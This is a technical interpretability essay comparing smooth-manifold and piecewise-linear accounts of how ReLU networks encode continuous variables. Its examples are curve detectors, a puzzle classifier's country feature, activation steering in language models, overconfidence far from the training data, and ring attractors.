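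The artificial arcs pose the most serious problem for a smooth tuning curve. Changes in orientation or curvature too small to notice sometimes shifted a neuron's activation by several standard deviations, and the researchers concluded that curve detectors are fragile. The broad bell shape is therefore an average over a more irregular response, and turning angles measured at very fine spacing might not converge to a stable curvature. The irregularity could come from region boundaries or from the drawing of the arcs, since small changes to an arc also change which pixels it covers. Comparing where the jumps occur with where earlier neurons switch on or off would distinguish these explanations.

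### A closed loop with ripples

The ten neurons' activations trace a closed loop that isn't a flat circle as an arc turns. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* compares Haiku's character-count features to these curve detectors, because in both cases one detector after another activates as a continuous variable changes. The loop should have ripples, as Haiku's counting curve does.

The idealised family shows how narrow tuning produces ripples in a curve code. Each neuron responds to only a quarter of the orientations, so its tuning curve contains waves that complete two, three or more cycles per turn, as well as the basic one-cycle wave. The table gives each wave's share of the code's variance, again calculated directly.

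| Cycles per turn of the arc | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 46% |
| 2 | 32% |
| 3 | 16% |
| 4 and 5 | 6% |

Each of the first three waves takes up two dimensions, so six dimensions hold 94% of the variance. A plot of the first two principal components would show an almost perfect circle and leave out more than half the variance. The ripples separate neighbouring orientations more sharply than a flat circle would. Gorton's paper plots tuning curves rather than the loop, but ripples like these follow from the tuning widths alone.

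They also affect the choice of dictionary. Goodfire has applied its block-sparse featurizers to the curve detectors. A two-dimensional block would be enough for a flat circle but capture less than half of the idealised code. Goodfire reports that removing the encoder's ReLU, which allows negative coefficients, mattered in every version of the method.

People now cite many examples of curved features, including the orientation circle. Goodfire calls the evidence for such structure "abundant and undeniable" and cites 2024 work by Gorton in support. The evidence described here for InceptionV1 is good evidence that the responses are ordered by orientation, but it does not show that later layers use the orientation as a single quantity.

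### The country feature

The text classifier comes from BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*, a 2026 competition. A fixed encoder turns a short text into 384 numbers, and a five-layer ReLU network uses them to predict eight yes-or-no properties, such as whether the text mentions a food or a country. After a particular layer, seven of the properties each have a single direction. Entrants had to find the eighth property and describe its geometry.

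Several entrants posted their analyses of the same small network online. These posts are informal and not peer reviewed. They agree that the eighth feature is "country" and that the layer is the third ReLU, whose output has 64 numbers. BlueDot lists the winners and the correct submissions but gives no official solution to compare the posts with.

One solver trained a linear probe for country on each of three neighbouring layers. Accuracy was 0.99 at the first layer, 0.43 at the middle one and 0.96 at the last. A small neural network trained on the middle layer's 64 activations reached 0.96, so the information was present there. The solver then projected those activations onto a single direction and multiplied the result by +1 for sentences about food and −1 for the others. A linear probe on the product reached 0.93.

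Solvers described the geometry as nested, folded or an XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). A simplified example shows how these descriptions fit together. Let p be a sentence's position along the food direction, measured from the middle of the data. In the example, each of the four kinds of sentence has a round-number value of p.

| Sentence mentions | Position p | Absolute value of p | 2 − \|p\| |
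|---|---|---|---|
| Neither food nor country | −3 | 3 | −1 |
| Country only | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Food and country | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Food only | 3 | 3 | −1 |

The value of p is positive for sentences about food and negative for the rest. Sentences that mention a country lie between the two groups that don't, so a plot of p looks nested. Taking the absolute value of p brings the two outer groups together and the two inner groups together, so one threshold can separate sentences that mention a country from those that don't. Multiplying p by +1 for sentences about food and −1 for the rest has the same effect. The pattern resembles XOR because mentioning a country lowers p in sentences about food and raises it in the rest.

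The XOR is in the activations, not the labels. A second solver compared the country label with the XOR, AND and OR of every pair of the other seven labels, and none of the 63 combinations matched it more than 51.2% of the time. The solver also found that the most important direction for country had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the food direction. The squared position along the food direction predicted country with an AUC of 0.976, about as well as a quadratic formula using eight principal components.

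The linear probe's failure is less complete than solvers often say. The second solver's sample contains 1,500 sentences in four groups of nearly equal size. If the groups do not overlap, a boundary that cuts off the food-only sentences and assigns everything else to "country" is right for about 75% of the sample. Ordinary logistic regression doesn't find this boundary because the two classes have almost the same average position. A probe accuracy near 0.5 therefore means the fitting method found no useful direction, but other flat boundaries might still do better than chance.

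### Fold or bullseye

A third solver found a different shape by training a probe to predict country from two numbers, each a learned weighted sum of the 64 activations, and plotting the sentences on those two axes. Country sentences lay near the centre and the others lay further out. A sentence's direction from the centre predicted food with an accuracy of 0.983 and sentiment with 0.980, but gave no useful information about country.

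A causal test showed that the network uses distance from the centre of the bullseye to predict whether a sentence mentions a country. When the solver moved sentences without a country towards the centre, the country prediction flipped in 82.1% of cases. When it moved country sentences outwards, the prediction flipped in 99.2%. The other seven predictions changed in at most 1.2% of cases.

But the same solver's figures suggest that most of this picture is unnecessary. Distance from the centre predicted country with an accuracy of 0.948, and a small neural probe given only one projected number reached 0.947. A probe given both numbers reached 0.973, so the second dimension does carry some information, but the radius does not capture it.

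The fold also has a much shorter description. Food is one of the seven linear features, so any description of the layer already includes its direction. To read country as well, we need to add only a midpoint and a threshold. The bullseye needs a centre, a radius and a second direction with 64 entries, plus more numbers if its edge is not circular.

The plot does not really show a ring either. Food and sentiment are both yes-or-no properties, so their combinations give four main directions from the centre. The country sentences formed four small clusters, and the circle drawn through them is mostly the analyst's addition, as it was for the seven days of the week. There is no continuous angle for the rest of the ring to represent.

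In the fold, the score for country is 2 − ReLU(p) − ReLU(−p). It needs two ReLU units and has two linear pieces that meet at p = 0. The boundary between them also separates sentences about food from the rest, so here the pieces match a difference in meaning.

The actual network uses more than two units to read country. According to the third solver, each of the 16 most important units in the next layer responds on the outer side of a line across the plane. The lines face different directions, and the sum of the units' outputs approximates the distance from the centre. This is the octagon readout from the background section with unevenly spaced units. Sixteen lines in general position would divide the plane into 137 regions, so an exact list of regions would be longer than either the fold or the bullseye. The fold is a piecewise explanation only after we merge regions whose maps have nearly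 the same effect on country.

The fold would be wrong about a country sentence whose activation was pushed far enough at right angles to the food direction, because p would stay near zero while the network's prediction flipped. When the solver placed activations all over the plane, including where no sentence lay, and left the other 62 dimensions unchanged, the network predicted "country" only inside a roughly elliptical area. The fold is the shorter account of the sentences people wrote, at nearly the same accuracy, but the bullseye is better for arbitrary edits to the activations, where the closed boundary matters.

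### A shape that the classifier ignores

The bullseye solver moved the activations and watched the output. Another entrant's experiment shows why this step is necessary. This entrant trained a new five-layer classifier on the same task, reserving three of the 64 numbers for a position on a shape chosen in advance. One version used a sphere and another a helix. Country sentences were supposed to lie closer than the rest to the sphere's centre or the helix's axis. A constant added to the three numbers kept the ReLU from cutting off part of the shape.

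The entrant measured whether the shape was present with a fixed rule that predicted country from the radius alone. To measure how much the classifier used the shape, the entrant replaced the three numbers with positions typical of country sentences, then with positions typical of other sentences, and recorded the average difference in the country logit between the two. The table gives both measures at three stages of the work.

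| Training target | Shape | AUC from radius | Change in country logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread all sentences over the shape | Sphere | 0.559 | 0.021 |
| | Helix | 0.310 | 0.037 |
| Also place the two classes at their own radii | Sphere | 0.9998 | 0.019 |
| | Helix | 0.9996 | 0.039 |
| Also make the output follow the shape | Sphere | 0.9997 | 3.08 |
| | Helix | 0.9940 | 1.90 |

In the first stage, the points covered the sphere almost evenly, but their radius was only weakly related to country, so a plot would have shown a clean sphere that lacked the intended meaning. In the second stage, the radius predicted country almost perfectly, yet replacing the code changed the output by only 0.019. If the network were undecided about a sentence, that would change the predicted probability of a country from 50% to about 50.5%.

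The classifier was still excellent, with an AUC of 0.9996 for country. It didn't need the sphere because the other 61 numbers also encoded country, and a linear probe on those alone reached 0.9998. Someone who had tested only whether the shape predicted country would have concluded that the network stored the feature on a sphere, which is true in a narrow sense but explains almost nothing about the network's answers.

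The last stage changed several parts of the training at once, so it is unclear which change mattered most. One measure can change greatly without the other, since the logit's response to the sphere grew about 160-fold while the AUC from the radius barely changed.

After further training, the entrant ran three more checks. Setting the three numbers to zero reduced the country AUC to 0.53 for the sphere and 0.57 for the helix. Swapping the codes of a country sentence and another sentence shifted their country logits in the expected directions. When the entrant increased the radius in steps from the inner value to the outer one, the logit fell at every step for both shapes. We would expect this fall if the network uses the radius, but either a smooth response or one made of straight pieces could produce it.

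The evidence that the orientation circle is present in InceptionV1 is much more thorough than the evidence for any shape in the puzzle. To test whether the network uses the circle, one could replace the activations for an arc in one orientation with those for an arc in another, at the same position in the image, and check whether the neurons in layer 4a respond as if the arc had turned. If single neurons in 4a depended on only one or two of the curve detectors, the circle would still summarize layer 3b well but would be a poor guide to how 4a uses that layer's output.

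## Where the two accounts predict different behaviour

For ordinary inputs, a curve and a list of linear regions can predict a network's output about equally well, so to see which explains more, we need cases where their predictions differ. They can differ when an intervention moves the activations off the curve, when a small step crosses a region boundary, when an input is far from the training data, or when a network repeatedly feeds its output back into itself.

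### Straight lines and curved paths

Steering means changing a network's activations while it runs in order to change its output. The usual method adds a multiple of a fixed vector, which moves the activation along a straight line. If the values lie on a circle, this line leaves the circle. The midpoint between two points an angle Δ apart on a unit circle is cos(Δ/2) from the centre. This distance is 0.71 for points 90° apart and zero for opposite points, where the angle is undefined. A path along the circle stays at a distance of 1. The smooth account therefore predicts that straight-line steering will work for short moves and fail for long ones.

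Leaving the curve does not affect every readout, as the ring of eight units shows. (The ring calculations here and below are again direct, not from a published source.) Halfway between the codes for 0° and 180°, the units at 0° and 180° both output 0.5. No input can produce this code, because opposite units are never on together. The first readout returns zero, so the angle is lost. But the outputs still sum to 2.414, as they do at both ends, so a later layer that used only the sum would be unaffected. To predict which readouts change, we need to know each readout's map as well as the shape of the curve.

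Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared curved and straight paths through the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model simple addition questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, averaged the layer 28 activations for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve to the model's normal output probabilities. For each pair of answers, they took 50 points along the first curve and 50 along a straight line, replaced the last token's activation with each point in turn, and added up the distances from the resulting outputs to the second curve. A lower total means more natural outputs.

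| Task | Along the curve | Straight line | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 2.7 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 3.0 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 2.9 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 2.6 |

Along the curve, probability moved through neighbouring answers in order. Along the straight line, it jumped between non-neighbouring answers, and near the middle of the line, unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single answer.

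Wurgaft and colleagues also chose an ordered series of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it, starting from a straight line. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the fitted curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. For ages, the figures were only 0.47 and 0.24. This is good evidence that the curve affects the output, because the search aimed only at the outputs.

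The size of the advantage in the table is less certain. The straight-line runs replaced the whole activation, while the runs along the curve replaced only 64 principal components and kept the rest of the prompt's activation. Some of the difference may therefore come from the straight-line runs losing information about the prompt. Runs also score better on this measure if they pass through the answers in between, which may not matter to someone who only wants to change Monday to Thursday.

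The experiment compares a curve with one long straight line. A chain of short straight lines, each joining one day to the next, would also pass through the days in order. If the values lay on a circle, the chain's distance from the centre would never fall below about 0.90 of the radius for seven days, or 0.97 for twelve months. The results favour following the order of the values, but they don't show that a smooth curve works better than a chain of short lines.

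In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) found that steering in a straight line can change a quantity it was not meant to change. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one had roughly the right mean and spread. As the mean varied from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations followed a curve. Steering in a straight line from 300 towards 700 made the predictions far too spread out by the time their mean reached 500. Steering along the curve kept the spread close to its target. Another method, using directions from a family of linear probes, kept the spread steady only for means between about 300 and 500.

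Steering along a straight line could have worked here. If the model's log-probabilities exactly matched normal distributions, averaging those for means of 300 and 700 would give a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and the same standard deviation. Steering in the last layer is close to averaging log-probabilities, so the extra spread may come from the model giving too much probability to numbers far from the mean. If so, the curve is partly due to the model's errors.

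Wurgaft and colleagues also steered the world model of a car in a valley, where moving along the string of encodings moves the car. A straight path between two positions produced blurred or ambiguous images of the car, then a sudden jump to the end point. Goodfire adds that some straight paths run into the encoding of an unrelated position, and the car appears there. This can happen because the string folds back on itself, which gives the left wall and the goal neighbouring encodings. Distances between the model's "beliefs" about position had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the string, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. However, the researchers calculated those beliefs from how close an encoding was to points on the string, which partly guarantees the high correlation, so the blurred images are better evidence.

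Curved paths should help less where the representation is nearly flat. *PersonaManifold* (2026) reports this for the personas a language model can adopt. When two personas are about as far apart along the manifold as in a straight line, the curved and straight paths nearly coincide. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) varied the curvature directly, using artificial data on patches of a sphere in 512 dimensions. At high curvature, their nonlinear method strayed about a third as far from the surface as straight-line steering did. They also report better control of several behaviours in Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini.

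Their evidence that these models' activations are curved is weaker. It relies on the ratio of a curved distance, measured in activation space, to a straight one, measured between compressed versions of the activations. A decompression step that doubled every distance would give a ratio of 2 without any curvature.

*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) removed the need to average labelled examples and prescribe the order of the values. Its method reached the intended answer on all four arithmetic tasks tested, but took more natural paths than other methods only when there were fewer possible answers.

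The dip in radius may also matter less than one would expect from the circle's geometry. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports that, in seven language models, probes given only an activation's direction identified concepts almost as well as probes given the whole activation, while probes given only its length performed near chance. On a flat circle, the midpoint between 0° and 90° still points towards 45°, so a readout that ignored length would give the right angle. But the paper also reports that length matters for stable text generation. The circle is also only part of the full activation, so shrinking it weakens it relative to the rest.

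None of these results comes from a pure ReLU network. The language models are not piecewise linear, and the car model contains a recurrent unit with smooth gates. The nearest equivalent in a ReLU network is the bullseye test on the country classifier. In that network, we could calculate the output along any straight path exactly, one linear region at a time.

### Small steps and the nearest boundary

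If an input x lies in region r, a small step s changes the output of a ReLU network by exactly A_r s, provided that x + s is still in the region. We can also calculate how far x is from the nearest boundary. Within the region, the weighted sum that enters each unit's ReLU is an affine function of the network's input, cᵢ·x + eᵢ, even for units in deep layers. The distance to the boundary is

min over i of |cᵢ·x + eᵢ| / ‖cᵢ‖.

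For the ring, the example point x is at 40° on the unit circle, five degrees before the boundary at 45°. The unit closest to switching is the one at 315°, which outputs 0.087. Its vector has length one, so 0.087 is also the distance from x to the boundary. The table gives the sum of the eight outputs as x moves round the circle, alongside two predictions. The smooth account predicts the best constant, 2.514. The other prediction applies the affine map for the sector from 0° to 45° at every point.

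| Position of x | Actual sum | Smooth account | Map of the first sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40° | 2.492 | 2.514 | 2.492 |
| 45° | 2.414 | 2.514 | 2.414 |
| 47° | 2.448 | 2.514 | 2.378 |
| 50° | 2.492 | 2.514 | 2.318 |
| 60° | 2.591 | 2.514 | 2.073 |

The smooth account has its largest error at the boundary, 45°. It predicts that moving x along the circle has no effect, but the sum falls as x approaches 45° and rises afterwards. The sector's map is exact up to 45°, but at 47° it is slightly worse than the smooth account's constant. A single region's map is therefore useful only if we know where the region ends. The full piecewise account would switch to the next map at 45° and make no error.

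Adding units improves the smooth account's prediction of the sum faster than its prediction of the slope. Doubling the number of units cuts the error in the value to about a quarter, but only halves the largest slope, which is about π/n of the sum for n units. A smooth description can therefore be accurate enough to predict an output and still predict poorly how that output responds to a small change in the input.

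### Far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a ReLU classifier generally becomes almost certain of one class as we move indefinitely far from the data. A ReLU network has finitely many linear regions, and each is convex, so if we multiply an input x by a growing factor t, we cross a limited number of boundaries and then stay in one region. In that region, the class scores are t A_r x + b_r, the formula that explained the scaling results for InceptionV1. The gap between two classes' scores grows in proportion to t, unless their rows of A_r give the same result for x. Classifiers usually convert scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on these gaps, so the probability of one class approaches 1. For example, if there are two classes and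 the gap is 0.1t, the favoured class has a probability of 73% when t is 10, 99.3% when t is 50, and 99.995% when t is 100.

The theorem holds for almost every direction, as long as no region's map has two identical rows. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for a normally trained network. They also point out that temperature scaling, which divides the scores by a constant before the softmax, doesn't solve the problem, because the gaps still grow without limit. Rejecting low-confidence inputs doesn't help either, because the classifier's confidence is high.

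Suppose a classifier uses the ring's first readout to decide whether x is in the upper half of the plane, with the vertical component of 2x as the gap between its two scores. At 10° on the unit circle, the gap is 0.35 and the probability of "upper" is 59%. At the same angle but 20 times as far from the origin, the probability is 99.9%. The smooth account doesn't predict this change, because it describes a curve fitted to the training data with angle as the only coordinate.

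The overconfidence arises because the scores keep growing with distance, not because the ReLU has a corner. An ordinary linear classifier becomes overconfident in the same way, and so would a ReLU network with each ReLU replaced by softplus, which only rounds off the corner. Hein and colleagues contrast this with radial basis function networks, whose units respond less the further an input is from the training examples. They prove that far from the data such a network gives every class almost the same probability. The piecewise account is useful here because it identifies the map that applies far away, which can't be determined from the data or from a curve through them.

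Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues acknowledge this, although similar methods can still find meaningless images that a classifier labels with high confidence. To reduce this problem, they made half of each training batch noise images and trained the network to give every class the same probability on them. The network still made high-confidence predictions close to the noise images, so they then searched near each noise image for the point where the network was most confident and trained on that point instead. They report much lower confidence on noise and on images from unrelated datasets, with a similar error rate on the original task.

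The trained network is still a ReLU network, so the theorem applies outside the range of valid pixels. Unbounded regions can also be near the data, as Gaines and Bi found in the last few layers of two image classifiers. The map that classifies an ordinary image could therefore also make confidence grow without limit.

### Storing an angle in a few neurons

The number of units matters much more when a network has to remember a value by feeding its activity back into itself. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, give a simple example with two neurons that inhibit each other:

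dx₁/dt = −x₁ + ReLU(1 − x₂)

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + ReLU(1 − x₁).

While both neurons are on, both activities change at the rate 1 − x₁ − x₂. Every point on the segment x₁ + x₂ = 1 is therefore a resting point, and the network can store any value along the segment. Neuroscientists call such a set of resting points a continuous attractor if nearby states move towards it. The smooth account describes the segment as a line with a coordinate.

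If the inhibition has a strength of 1 + ε instead of 1, the difference between the two activities, d, changes at the rate εd. When ε is positive, any difference grows until one neuron switches off, so the network can keep only two values. When ε is negative, every stored value drifts back to the middle. Whether the memory lasts therefore depends on the affine map of a single region, not on the shape of the segment.

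A ring attractor does the same job for an angle, such as the direction an animal is facing. Theories of such memories usually assume large networks, but fruit flies have a small head-direction system. In *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024) analysed recordings from flies walking in darkness and found that this system keeps a surprisingly continuous and accurate record of direction. They showed mathematically that even very small networks can store a continuous range of angles, but that doing so makes them sensitive to noise and to their exact tuning.

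The neurons in this model are threshold-linear, like ReLUs. Within one linear region, the resting points solve a set of linear equations, so a continuous range of them must be a straight segment. Ságodi and colleagues describe the full set as a polygon with one side per neuron, so a network with six neurons stores the angle on a hexagon.

Ságodi and colleagues added small random changes to the weights of this six-neuron network. The hexagon collapsed to between 2 and 12 isolated resting points, half of them unstable. A stored angle then drifts along the ring until it reaches a stable point. With six evenly spaced stable points, the final error can reach 30°. With only one, the stored angle is eventually lost completely. Over a range of sizes, the number of points depended on which weights changed and in what direction, not on how large the changes were.

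However, according to a theorem that Ságodi and colleagues use, a closed loop survives close to the original ring if the change to the weights is small enough. Nearby states still move towards the loop, and states on it drift slowly, with smaller changes causing slower drift. The theorem needs extra conditions for piecewise-linear networks, but the loop survived in their six-neuron tests. If an animal has to remember a direction for tens of seconds and the drift takes 1,000 seconds, the smooth account predicts its behaviour well. But to predict where the memory will end up, we need the maps along the segments.

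Networks that are not piecewise linear can also have isolated resting points. Ságodi and colleagues found them in several other ring models, including one that uses tanh. *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (2021), a review, attributes the fragmentation of continuous attractors to weights that are no longer symmetrical enough. Imperfect tuning causes the drift, and the straight segments make it easy to calculate.

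This is weak evidence about feedforward classifiers, which apply each layer only once. In the two-neuron network, an ε of 0.01 changes the difference between the activities by about 1% in one unit of time, and the difference takes about 69 units to double. A 1% error in a feedforward layer can't accumulate through repetition. In addition, Noorman and colleagues studied how a small circuit can be tuned, not what a classifier learns from data. The result is more relevant to recurrent networks that must hold a value over many steps.

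### Guarantees for every input

Testing a curve at sample points can miss its worst errors, even when the points are evenly spaced. The sum of the ring's outputs repeats every 45°, so it has the same value at any eight evenly spaced points on the circle. If those points lie in the middle of the sectors, that value is 2.613. An analyst would conclude that the sum is constant, although it falls by 7.6% at the boundaries between sectors.

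With the sector maps, checking the eight boundaries is instead guaranteed to find the minimum for the whole circle, because the sum within each sector is lowest at the two ends of the arc. The maps also limit how sensitive the readout can be. Each is a vector of length 2.613, so a step of length s can change the sum by at most 2.613s, wherever it starts and however many boundaries it crosses.

A useful proof about a large network doesn't always require listing every linear region. For example, the modular-addition proofs combined a smooth formula with a bound on the error from using finitely many neurons.

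The linear pieces therefore add the most to the smooth account when a representation uses few units, when we want to know how it behaves near a boundary, when inputs lie far from the training data, or when a guarantee has to cover the worst case. How many units count as few depends on the readout and the accuracy required. For the sum of the ring's outputs, 24 evenly spaced units keep the variation around the unit circle below 1%, but a gradient calculated at a boundary would still be wrong by about 13% of the sum per radian.
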